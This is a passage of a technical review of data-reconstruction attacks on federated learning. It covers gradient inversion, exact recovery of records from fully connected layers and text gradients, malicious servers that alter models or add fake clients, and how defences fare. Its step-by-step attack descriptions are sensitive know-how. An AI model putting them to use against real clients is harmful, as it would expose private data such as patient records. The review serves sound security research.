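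PGLC's reconstructions scored 0.22 to 0.47 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical, in tests with 10 clients and batches of 32 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Three earlier attacks scored 0.006 or less from the same position. PGLC also worked with 50 clients, although larger batches and more clients made its reconstructions worse. The main tests included only one image of the chosen class in each round. With two or four, the reconstructions began to mix features of similar images.

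In Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the attack reduced test accuracy from 69.8% to 62.0% when the attackers had data for only some classes, and to 64.9% when they had none for the chosen class. Accuracy did not fall when the attackers knew the distribution of every class. The paper says that the attack does not affect the model's overall performance, but these results do not clearly support that.

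### When defences against sabotage increase leakage

Servers can defend against sabotage with robust aggregation, which discards or gives less weight to updates that look unusual. The Krum rule measures how far each client's update is from its nearest neighbours and keeps only the one with the smallest total distance. The new global model then contains a single client's update, which any client can recover by subtracting the old model from the new one. Other rules are less extreme but also leave fewer clients in the average.

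Yue and colleagues tested the robust aggregation rules Krum, median, DnC and FreqFed. Robust aggregation made reconstruction easier both when the attacker only listened and when it trained on mislabelled images. In some cases, the defence worked against the sabotage but still harmed privacy. When the attacker reversed signs, DnC raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 45.6% to 60.9%, but could leave the attacker with better reconstructions than no defence would. The median improved privacy in the same setting. Overall, they estimated that a badly chosen defence improved the attacker's image quality by 10–15%.

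A similar effect appeared when clients added noise to their own updates for differential privacy. In the first 20 rounds, reconstruction error was lower with more noise, meaning the attacker recovered the images more accurately. The strongest noise protected the images only later. Combining Krum with noise did not reliably help. When the attacker sabotaged training, the combination consistently gave lower reconstruction error than no defence.

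According to Yue and colleagues, noise slows training, so the model stays longer in the early state in which updates reveal most. Noise cannot make a given update more informative, and the differential privacy guarantee holds throughout, regardless of the measured error.

Pixel error is a weak guide to the quality of the reconstructions. Without sabotage or defences, the attack had an average pixel error of 0.29 on MNIST and 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST in the first round. If pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, a plain grey rectangle of average brightness would score about 0.31 and 0.35. The reconstructions show recognisable shapes, which a grey rectangle does not, but a 10–15% improvement in pixel error could come partly from blander images. The tests also cover only ten clients and two datasets of small, simple images.

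Results from Wei and colleagues give limited support to the finding that robust aggregation helps an attacker. They score images by LPIPS, a measure of visible difference; lower scores mean the image is closer to the original. Averaged over their datasets, PGLC scored 0.377 without robust aggregation. It did slightly better against two rules, scoring 0.358 against Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one, and 0.350 against a rule called Bulyan. It did worse against two others, scoring 0.387 and 0.462, but none of the four stopped the attack.

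The conclusion about Krum is better supported, because the loss of privacy follows from the rule itself. Robust rules also conflict with secure aggregation, since they normally have to compare the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. In 2020, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues called protection against both sabotage and privacy attacks an open problem.

### Collusion

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, three clients held 5, 8 and 11, and the server learned only the total of 24. If the first and third clients tell each other their values, they can subtract 5 and 11 from 24 and find that the second client holds 8. With any number of clients, if all but one collude, they can subtract their own updates from the exact sum to find the last update. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because the colluding clients use only their own updates and the sum that the protocol is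 meant to produce. The remaining options are to add noise, so that nobody learns the exact sum, or to make sure that each round has enough honest clients.

An honest client is better protected when its values are summed with those of more honest clients. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) measures this in networks without a server, where participants exchange values with their neighbours. Colluding participants can split such a network into separate groups of honest participants and learn the sum of each group's values. In a simulated network of 50 participants, each using one image per update, image reconstruction was best for a group of one and became steadily worse for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Reconstruction was also poor when a group held two images with the same label.

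A server may be able to create fake clients instead of persuading real ones to collude. In a 2023 attack by Boenisch and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, the server fills a round of M participants with M − 1 fake devices and one victim. The server already knows the updates that the fake devices send, so it can work out the victim's update from the secure sum.

This also weakens a form of differential privacy in which clients share the work of adding noise. Each client adds noise with variance proportional to 1/(M − 1), assuming the others will add theirs. If the fake devices add none, only the victim's share remains. In a round of M = 101 participants, the noise in the victim's update then has about a tenth of the intended standard deviation. To be protected from such a server, a client has to add all the noise itself or be able to check that the other participants are real.

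Servers can also collude with each other. In *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, Huang (2026) considers a client that uses the same data to train models for several servers, as might happen when companies recruit overlapping groups of users. The servers, all honest-but-curious, recognise the shared client, perhaps by its IP address, and compare the updates it sent them.

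The servers start from one set of random images. Each calculates how those images should change to match the update it received, and they combine the changes. If they are training the same model for the same task, they take an unweighted average. With different tasks, the changes may conflict or differ greatly in size, so Huang weights them using a Nash bargaining game, a method from game theory for finding a compromise that benefits every party. Each additional update narrows the set of images that could have produced all the updates.

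On MNIST, a basic attack by one server began to fail at a batch of eight images, while two colluding servers still obtained similar images at 64. Huang also tested CIFAR-100 images against four defences: noise, limits on gradient size, removal of most gradient entries and a pruning method called Soteria. Two servers with the same task beat the best single-server attack by 12 to 17 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio. A gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error. When the two servers had different tasks, using both servers' updates instead of just one's gained at least 12 decibels against three of the defences, but only 0.5 against noise.

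Each additional server helped the attack less, with hardly any difference between four and five. The attack also needs the client's individual update from each server. If every server used secure aggregation, the servers could compare only sums that include other clients' data.

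## Reconstructing data from one client's update

In plain FedSGD, the server has both wₜ and the client's gradient gₖ, which is all it needs to test a guess about the client's data. If it guesses a photo and a label, it can compute the gradient they would produce and compare it with gₖ. Gradient inversion searches for a guess whose gradient closely matches gₖ. An honest-but-curious server can run this search without the client noticing, because all the computation happens on the server after the update arrives.

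### Searching for data that match the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the objective that this attack and its successors share as:

minimise over x and y:  D( ∇ℓ(wₜ; x, y), gₖ ) + λ R(x)

Here x is the guessed data and y the guessed labels. D measures the distance between two gradients, R is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The server then runs a loop:

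1. Infer the label y from gₖ, or search for it along with the image.
2. Start with an image x of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient that x and y would have produced at wₜ.
4. Measure its distance from gₖ and add the penalty.
5. Work out how that total would change with each pixel, and move every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
6. Return to step 3.

This loop keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data, the reverse of ordinary training. Guo and colleagues ran it for 24,000 iterations per attack.

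Zhu, Liu and Han measured the squared Euclidean distance between the gradients, used no penalty, and searched for the image and label together. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhu, Liu and Han's public code attacked small networks with smooth activation functions. In 2020, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen noticed that the server can often read the label from the gradient. For a single record, the gradient for the output bias of class c is p − 1 if c is the true label and p otherwise, where p is the probability the model gave to c, so only the true label's entry is negative.

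Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues changed the distance and added a penalty in *Inverting Gradients* (2020):

1 − ⟨∇ℓ(wₜ; x, y), gₖ⟩ / ( ‖∇ℓ(wₜ; x, y)‖ ‖gₖ‖ ) + λ TV(x)

The first part is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. This helps because gradients shrink as a model improves. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images over speckled ones. Photographs are generally smooth, so the server needs no data resembling the client's to use this term. These changes made the attack work on larger images and on ResNets, a standard family of deep image classifiers. Valadi and colleagues observe that the core objective has hardly changed since. Many later gains came from extra knowledge, such as batch statistics or an image generator.

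### Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

Some models let the server skip the search. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and adds a bias. For neuron i, with weights Wᵢⱼ and bias βᵢ:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + βᵢ

Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises zᵢ by xⱼ times that amount. Raising the bias raises zᵢ by the amount itself. By the chain rule:

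∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂zᵢ) · xⱼ

∂ℓ/∂βᵢ = ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ

Dividing the first line by the second removes the unknown factor and leaves the input:

xⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ) / (∂ℓ/∂βᵢ)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and the client's update contains the weight gradients (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient 0.2. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the exact record, (0.6/0.2, 1.0/0.2) = (3, 5). The attacker needs only one neuron with a non-zero bias gradient.

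If the client also trains on a second record, (1, 1), whose bias gradient at this neuron is 0.3, that record's weight gradients are (0.3, 0.3). The server receives only the totals, which are (0.9, 1.3) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing them gives (1.8, 2.6), a mixture of 40% of the first record and 60% of the second, in proportion to their bias gradients. The bias gradients can also have opposite signs. If the second record's were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the division would give (5, 9), which lies outside the range between the two records.

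If the fully connected layer comes first in the network, its input is the client's data. If it comes later, the server recovers only the intermediate values that earlier layers computed from the data. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, so the identity is less useful against them.

### Separating the records in a batch

ReLU, a common activation function, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so a record that gives a neuron a negative input contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. This happens for about half of all record-neuron pairs. With the two records above, about a quarter of the neurons would respond only to (3, 5) and another quarter only to (1, 1), and their ratios would match those records exactly. Neurons that respond to both would give mixtures that vary from neuron to neuron, so a server that finds (3, 5) at many neurons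 can conclude that it is a real record.

Counting repeats fails for larger batches. With 24 records, only about one neuron in 700,000 responds to exactly one of them. SPEAR, an attack that Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues published in 2024, combines the evidence from many neurons instead. Its successor *SPEAR++* (2025) sets out the algebra. Take a layer with m neurons and n inputs, and a batch of B records. Put the records in the rows of a matrix X, and let E hold the values ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ, with a row for each neuron and a column for each record. The layer's weight gradient G is their product:

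G = E X

The server knows G and wants X. It can easily split G into some pair of factors of the right shape, G = L R, but infinitely many pairs would do. The true one differs from it by an unknown B × B matrix Q:

E = L Q,  X = Q⁻¹ R

The server can identify Q by looking for zeros. If q is a correct column of Q, then Lq is one record's column of E and about half its entries are zero, whereas a wrong q gives almost none. SPEAR picks B − 1 rows of L at random and solves for the q that makes the corresponding entries of Lq zero. If the chosen rows all belong to neurons that were inactive for the same record, this q is that record's column, and many other entries of Lq are also zero. The bias gradient then fixes the scale of each column. Finally, the server runs the recovered records through the layer and checks that the inactive neurons are exactly those with zeros in E. With this check, the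 server can tell whether the reconstruction is right, which it cannot do by searching for matching gradients.

SPEAR chooses B − 1 neurons at random, which makes it too slow to be practical at a batch size of 24. The chance that a given record left all the chosen neurons inactive is about 1 in 2^(B−1), or 1 in 8.4 million for a batch of that size. *SPEAR++* replaces the random choice with an optimisation. It looks for a q of length 1 that minimises the sum of the absolute values in Lq, which tends to be small when many entries are zero. It repeats this from up to a million random starting points and collects the different solutions.

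The tests used a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A batch counted as recovered if its average peak signal-to-noise ratio exceeded 90 decibels. That threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00003 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1.

| Neurons in the layer | Share of batches recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 | 95% with 20 images, 77% with 25, 25% with 30 |
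| 1,000 | 100% with 65 images, 41% with 100, none with 150 |
| 4,000 | 100% with 150 images, 7% with 210 |

With a different optimiser, the last figure rose from 7% to 77%. The layer's width has to be much larger than the batch size, and was roughly 10 to 27 times as large in the cases where the attack recovered nearly every batch.

The attack also worked after local training. In one test, the client made 15 passes over 150 images in batches of 30, for a total of 75 steps, and *SPEAR++* still recovered 92% of the batches by a looser standard of 25 decibels. With updates clipped to a length of 2 and noise of 0.0001 added, it recovered 75% of batches of 20 by the same standard, but a useful differential privacy guarantee requires far more noise.

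### Text

Text suits exact recovery because a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a known list. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Like SPEAR, DAGER (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that every row of a layer's weight gradient G is a combination of the layer's inputs.

Suppose embeddings were only three numbers long and the client's text had two tokens, with embeddings (3, 5, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Every row of the gradient would be a combination of these two and end in zero, so the server could rule out a token with the embedding (2, 1, 4). A token with the embedding (2, 4, 0) would pass the test even though it isn't in the text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and such false matches are rare as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has numbers. In larger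 batches, the combinations can fill the whole space, and the test then rules out nothing. DAGER uses such tests to discard wrong pieces of text until only the client's own remains. Drencheva and colleagues applied the idea to graphs in 2025. Neither method works on photographs, because there is no finite list of possible photographs to check.

Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, also describe recovering text from the gradients that clients share when they fine-tune a language model together. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, think the threat to language models is limited so far. Published attacks tend to target text classifiers, while deployed models mostly learn to generate text. Large models also train on large batches, up to 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3, and clients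 often send gradients for only a small part of the model.

The batch size is the weakest of these arguments. DAGER's test would certainly fail on a batch of 3.2 million tokens, but that figure comes from training in a data centre, and a clinic fine-tuning a model on its own notes would use a far smaller batch. Partial gradients are a more serious obstacle if they leave out the layers that the test needs. Du and colleagues also point out that nobody has a good measure of leakage for text. A reconstruction could get nearly every character of a test result right and still reverse the result by changing "negative" to "positive".

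### Larger batches and larger images

If an image model has no suitable fully connected layer, the server has to use the search instead. Several groups have studied how well the search works outside the conditions of the early papers.

Guo and colleagues ran Geiping's attack on ResNet-18 with 64 images from each of several datasets. Reconstruction got worse with larger batches, higher resolution and deeper networks. A single image on ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 on the smaller ResNet-18. They also derived an upper limit on the error that grows with √(B·C·H·W), where B is the batch size, C the number of colour channels, and H and W the image's height and width. The derivation assumes that the objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is generally not true of deep networks, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

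Images were also harder to reconstruct when they shared a label. In a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, the reconstructions scored 22.0 decibels when all the labels differed and 14.0 when all the labels were the same. Images of one class produce similar gradients, so their contributions are harder for the search to separate.

Du and colleagues tested four versions of the attack with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512. The attacks worked well only when images were smaller than about 64 × 64 pixels and batches had fewer than about 30 images. Even fairly good reconstructions could lack the private details. Reconstructions of clocks showed the outline but not the correct time, and others kept the background but lost the numbers or writing in front of it.

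Guo and colleagues also examined LoRA, a way to adapt a large model by training few parameters. The client freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them, so the server receives gradients for those matrices only. The attack still worked fairly well on CIFAR images and small photos of faces, but it failed on full-size photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Smaller base models leaked less, possibly because their LoRA matrices have fewer entries.

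### More local steps and coarser updates

A FedAvg update makes the search harder than a single gradient does because it covers more records and because the model's parameters change between the client's gradient computations. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, prove that the error from assuming that the client computed every gradient at the same parameter values is at most a constant times the parameters' average distance from those values, plus a term for the differences between batches. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to this error, since two large steps can move the parameters further than twelve tiny ones.

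Du and colleagues had a client take repeated training steps on the same four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images. They scored the reconstructions by LPIPS, which measures visible difference, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For CIFAR-100, the score rose from 0.005 after one step to 0.04 after two, 0.12 after four and 0.23 after eight. For CIFAR-10, it passed 0.1 at the second step. When the client split its data into ten batches, the attack failed whether or not the server knew the training settings, with scores of 0.143 and 0.145 on CIFAR-10.

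In Guo and colleagues' FedAvg tests on CIFAR-100, the attack worked better when the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. A server that treated the update as a single gradient scored 10.5 to 11.6 decibels, about what a plain grey image would get on this dataset, so it recovered practically nothing. A server that knew the settings could simulate the client's training on its guessed images, and scored 11.5 to 15.2 decibels. Against that server, with batches of 16, five passes protected the client no better than one. Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg can by itself resist this kind of attack. Their figures support that best for a server that doesn't know how its clients train, but the server usually sets the training configuration.

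Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which can also hinder attacks. Du and colleagues simulated 100 clients and tested four kinds of processing. Quantisation, which rounds every entry of the update to one of a few values, worked best. With two bits per entry, it stopped the attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 while reducing accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping the update to a maximum size did almost nothing to stop the attacks, even when it was severe enough to harm the model. Meng, Huang and colleagues, in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, agree that added noise badly degrades existing attacks, and propose an image generator to compensate.

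### Modern classifiers and object detectors

Valadi and colleagues studied an easy case for the attacker, in which the client trained on one image for one step and the server knew the label. They also strengthened the attack for models with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values by their mean and spread within the current batch. Clients often share running averages of these statistics, and the server can subtract its own earlier averages to get the exact mean and spread for the client's batch.

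They then attacked five classifiers at the standard ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224. Only the attack on Swin-T produced a partly recognisable picture. The reconstructions from two others showed traces of colour, and those from ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T were almost entirely noise. The attack on Swin-T also failed when the client trained on two images instead of one.

In what the researchers believe is the first test on object detectors, which find and label several things in a picture, all three models resisted reconstruction when clients trained in the usual way. The attack recovered faint but visible structure from one of them, YOLOv8-nano, when batch normalisation used fixed averages instead of the current image's statistics. Models use fixed averages when making predictions, but people don't normally train this one that way. Using the current image's statistics probably makes reconstruction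 harder because it ties the gradient to the image the attacker is trying to recover.

Small design choices had large effects. The attack recovered recognisable images when ResNet-18 applied normalisation and activation before each convolution, but failed on a version of the same depth and width that applied them after.

An attack may fail because the gradient holds too little usable information or because the search doesn't find the image. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image, and at each point compared the step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. For the detectors in normal training, a random step lowered the objective more than the correct one did at roughly nine points in ten. At those points, the objective doesn't guide a search that starts from noise towards the true image. For YOLOv8-nano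 with fixed averages, no random step lowered the objective more than the correct one did.

Valadi and colleagues tested a range of models, but they used only one target image in each setting, and they had picked the ImageNet target because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. The random-step test could not distinguish between models at 224 × 224. They also warn that common medical-imaging systems, which use small convolutional networks and low resolution, more closely resemble the setups they found vulnerable.

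### Stronger attacks

*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. Its attack, FedLeak, makes two main changes to the loop. First, it compares only the largest half of the entries in the guess's gradient, on the grounds that small entries mostly add noise. Second, it computes the pixel changes both at the current guess and at a point a short distance away, then blends the two results, which shortens the step when they disagree. The server has no data resembling the client's and no batch statistics.

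Fan and colleagues based their test conditions on a review of published federated systems and industrial software. They used 100 clients, pre-trained weights and batches of 16 to 64, and attacked at the start of training and every 2,000 rounds up to round 10,000. On CIFAR-10 with 16 images, FedLeak scored 23.1 decibels, compared with 11.3 for the best of three older attacks. With 64 full-size images per batch, it scored 22.2 on photographs of skin lesions and 16.1 on microscope images of lung and colon tissue.

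In the hardest test, clients took 12 steps on batches of 16 tissue images. FedLeak's score fell from 18.4 decibels after one step to 13.6 after 12, compared with 10.4 for the best competing attack. Three volunteers judged whether the reconstructions showed the same things as the originals. They found a strong match in 20.4% of cases for FedLeak and 0.35% for the competing attack, which used an image generator.

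Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, traced another weakness of these attacks to the model's random starting weights. Some ways of drawing these weights produce gradients with more zeros, which were associated with worse reconstructions. On CIFAR-10, Geiping's attack scored 37.9 decibels with one common method and 22.7 with another. Their remedy has two stages. The first matches only the gradient's direction, emphasizing the entries where the client's gradient isn't zero. The second matches the sizes of the entries to bring out detail.

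In the most favourable comparison, this raised the score from 25.4 to 47.7 decibels, cutting the squared error by a factor of about 170. The gain applies to starting conditions that had troubled earlier attacks. Across batch sizes and numbers of local steps, Zhu and colleagues describe their method only as competitive with the best existing ones, so the result addresses the doubts about FedAvg less than the size of the gain suggests.

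Xia and colleagues designed NL-SME to attack FedAvg. It builds on an earlier method, SME, which looks for one point on the straight line between the initial and final models where the guessed images' gradient best matches the update, and so avoids simulating the client's training. NL-SME lets the point leave the line and averages the gradients at two points on either side of it. On CIFAR-100, NL-SME scored 4.65 decibels higher than SME. The attack requires the server to know the labels and the model to use fixed normalisation averages during training. Valadi and colleagues found YOLOv8-nano vulnerable under the same normalisation condition.

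### Why the results disagree

| Source | Attack | What the client did | Model and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Geiping's, from 2020 | 1 to 5 passes | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10.5 to 15.2 dB |
| Du and colleagues | Gradient matching with smoothness penalty | 1 to 8 steps on 4 or 8 images | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Unrecognisable by the fourth step |
| Valadi and colleagues | Geiping's, plus normalisation statistics | 1 step on 1 image | Five classifiers on ImageNet, three detectors | Partial success on Swin-T only, in normal training |
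| Fan and colleagues | FedLeak | 12 steps on 16 images each | ResNet10, tissue images | 13.6 dB, a fifth recognisable |
| *SPEAR++* | Exact recovery | 75 steps on 150 images in all | Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 92% of batches above 25 dB |

Part of the disagreement is about how well the attacks search. Fan and colleagues tested an older attack on a small network with one image. The gradient of its final guess was 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's, while the gradient of the true image with visible noise added was less than 0.1 away, so the attack had stopped well short of the best match. Negative results with Geiping's attack, such as Guo and colleagues', may therefore understate what an update reveals. Search quality could also explain why Guo and colleagues found that deeper ResNets leak less, while Fan and colleagues found that deeper and wider ones leak more. A larger model gives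 the attacker more numbers to match but a more complicated objective to search, so extra parameters that hinder a weak search could help a better one.

Valadi and colleagues hold that the limit lies in the gradients themselves. When they started the search from the true image with some noise mixed in, the result for CIFAR-10 versions of ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T was only as good as the starting point, as though the gradient had contributed little. But ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, while a full-size colour image has 150,528 values. With so many more equations than unknowns, the gradient very probably does determine the image, but gradient matching can't extract it, though a better method might.

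Fan and colleagues use this kind of count to argue that the matching image is almost certainly unique. The argument works for small batches but fails in some of their own tests, where 64 full-size images have 9.6 million values and ResNet10 has roughly 5 million parameters. Du and colleagues prove that when the data have more values than the gradient has entries, some other batch produces the same gradient. FedLeak still recovered a good deal of the data in those tests, presumably because real photographs are smooth and most of the other matching batches would look like noise.

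The two groups' results come closest to conflicting on vision transformers. FedLeak scored 15.6 decibels on one with a batch of 32 tissue images, while Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise from theirs with a single photograph. The attacks, images and measures all differed. Running FedLeak on Valadi and colleagues' models would do much to resolve the apparent conflict.

Differences in learning rate explain some of the conflicting results on local steps. Fan and colleagues' clients used a rate of 0.0001, so 12 steps probably moved the model very little and produced an update close to a single gradient over 12 × 16 = 192 images. Such a gradient is hard to invert because it combines so many images, and the model's small movement adds little protection. A client with a higher learning rate would be better protected after the same number of steps.

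The groups also set different standards for success. Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable when its LPIPS score exceeds 0.1. FedLeak's reconstructions of tissue images averaged 0.34, yet the volunteers still recognised a fifth of them. An average can hide a minority of good reconstructions, which still breach the privacy of the people whose data they reveal. By contrast, Fan and colleagues compared each original with the reconstruction most like it, which overstates the attack's success when the images in a batch look alike.

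Du and colleagues recommend quantisation to two bits per entry, but Fan and colleagues did not test that setting against FedLeak. They tested four bits and one bit, and found that quantisation strong enough to stop the attack cut the model's accuracy to 10%. The evidence on noise is clearer. Combined with another defence, noise stopped FedLeak completely at ε = 100 or below, and ε = 100 is a much weaker guarantee than the ε = 10 that practitioners call reasonable. However, adding noise reduces accuracy, which can fall steeply on complex images.

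All of these attacks need the client's individual update. FedLeak worked much less well when the server saw only the sum of two clients' updates, and it became ineffective with three. Fan and colleagues also measured how much computation time secure aggregation adds, which might explain why some operators go without it. In their setup, it added about 700 seconds per client in each round, while the training itself took 2.6 seconds.

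The risk of reconstruction also depends heavily on the model's first layer, so findings from photographs can mislead when applied to other data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient information from the model's weights, and the project ended without an extension. Valadi and colleagues cite the case to show what can happen when the risk is estimated poorly. But the pilot's model used tables of patient data, and neural networks for tables commonly begin with a fully connected layer. With such a layer, the server may be able to compute the records exactly, so the resistance of modern image classifiers is not evidence that a model like this is safe.

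## Reconstructing data by altering the model sent to clients

An honest-but-curious server can only analyze the updates that clients compute from the agreed model, but a malicious server can send each client parameters that make the client's data easy to reconstruct from its gradient. The client still runs its ordinary training code and returns an update in the usual form.

Altering the model lets the server control how records mix. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient reveals a record exactly only if no other record activated the neuron. In an ordinary model, which records activate which neurons is a matter of chance, so *SPEAR++* had to search for useful patterns, whereas a malicious server can set one up in advance.

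### Sorting records into bins

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights, so that all of them measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness. Each neuron has a different bias, which sets the brightness an image must exceed for the neuron to respond.

Take the records (3, 5) and (1, 1) from the earlier example, whose averages are 4 and 1. Neuron 1 has a threshold of 0.5 and responds to both records. Neuron 2 has a threshold of 2 and responds only to (3, 5). With the same bias gradients as before, 0.2 for (3, 5) and 0.3 for (1, 1), the server can calculate:

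| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0.9, 1.3) | 0.5 | (1.8, 2.6), a mixture |
| Neuron 2 | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.2 | (3, 5) |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | (1, 1) |

With many neurons, the thresholds divide the range of brightness into bins. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's removes the contribution of every image that activated both, leaving only the images in the bin between their thresholds. If that bin contains one image, the server gets an exact copy. The subtraction works only if each image that activates both neurons contributes equally to their gradients. The server can ensure this by choosing the next layer's weights.

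The server needs to know roughly how brightness varies among the clients' images, so that it can make the bins equally likely. A small sample of similar images is enough. If n images fall independently into k equally likely bins, the chance that a given image has a bin to itself is

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹

For 64 images and 128 bins, this is 61%. Fowl and colleagues' formula gives lower figures because it treats every possible set of bin counts as equally likely.

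In one test, the server added a layer with 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 75.8 decibels, far above what FedLeak achieved on batches of the same size with an honest-but-curious server.

The server can also try to recover a single image from each batch. This requires only two bins, one narrow enough to hold one image on average, and adds about 1% to the parameters of a ResNet-18. By Fowl and colleagues' formula, the attack succeeds on one batch in four, regardless of batch size. If the images were independent, the success rate would be about 37%. In one test, the server extracted a photograph of a minibus from the average gradient of 16,384 images, and the number plate was legible.

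Local training makes reconstruction harder because the thresholds shift as the client updates the layer. Fowl and colleagues designed a variant with a different activation function. When the client split the 64 images across eight steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, about 70% of the reconstructions still matched the correct original.

Adding a layer changes the architecture, but if the model already begins with a large fully connected layer, as models for tabular data often do, the server only has to change parameters.

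### Why one neuron is not enough

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues published a related method, trap weights, in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021). The server gives each neuron random weights in which the negative ones outweigh the positive ones, so that most records fail to activate it. If exactly one record does, the ratio of the gradients reveals that record. To set the balance, the server multiplies the positive weights by a factor that it tunes on a batch of similar data. The factor is 0.7 for handwritten digits and 0.99 for ImageNet, but one tuned on a different dataset still works much better than unaltered weights.

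Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, proved that any method of this kind has a limit. A neuron's threshold is a flat boundary that cuts the space of possible records in two. To isolate a record with one neuron, the server needs a boundary with that record on one side and all the others on the other side. If the only feature is age, a single cut can isolate the youngest person or the oldest, but nobody in between. More features put more records on the outside of the cloud, but those in the middle stay out of reach. For n records with d normally distributed features, the expected number that a server can isolate grows no faster than

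(log n)^((d−1)/2)

With d fixed, the share of records at risk therefore shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. This matters most for tables, which often have few columns.

Two parallel boundaries avoid the limit, since a record in the middle of the cloud can lie alone in the strip between them. Fowl and colleagues' bins are strips of this kind, but placing them well takes some knowledge of the data. Diana and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a search over several rounds:

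1. The server spreads the thresholds evenly over the possible range and sends the model to the client.
2. If two neighbouring neurons return the same mixture, no record lies between them, and the server discards that strip.
3. It places the next round's thresholds inside the remaining strips.
4. It stops dividing a strip when the strip is narrower than a chosen width, ε.
5. Starting from one end, it recovers the records one by one and subtracts each from the mixtures that contain it.

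The server also sets the last layer so that the model gives every class nearly the same probability whatever the input. Each record's contribution then stays constant from round to round. The server needs no information about the data except the range of the features.

Diana and colleagues tested this on motion data from phones worn at the waist. The client had 4,096 records with 561 features each, and the layer had 1,000 neurons.

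| Rounds | Diana and colleagues | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 99% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 2.2% |

On full-size ImageNet photographs, the attack recovered the entire batch within ten rounds at every batch size tested. Unlike *SPEAR++*, it doesn't need a layer with more neurons than the batch has records. In the motion test, the layer had a quarter as many neurons as the client had records.

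However, the attack requires the same client to participate repeatedly and to compute its gradient on its whole dataset each time. The server chooses which clients participate, so it can keep selecting the same one as long as that client is online.

### Telling true reconstructions from false ones

Researchers usually measure an attack's success by comparing its output with the real data, which the adversary can't do. Diana and colleagues' attack produces a false record whenever two real ones lie closer together than ε, because it stops dividing the strip and treats their mixture as one record. *No More Guessing*, by the same research group, measured how often this happens with 2,048 Californian census records. Even with the best possible ε, the earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones after four rounds, so about 30% of its output was false.

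A person can often spot a blend of two photographs because it looks like a double exposure, but a blend of two rows in a table can look like a record of a third person. For example, blending the rows for a 30-year-old who works 20 hours a week and a 50-year-old who works 40 could produce a 40-year-old who works 30. An adversary that knew which columns hold whole numbers or yes-no answers could reject some blends, but *No More Guessing* assumes an adversary that knows only the range of each column.

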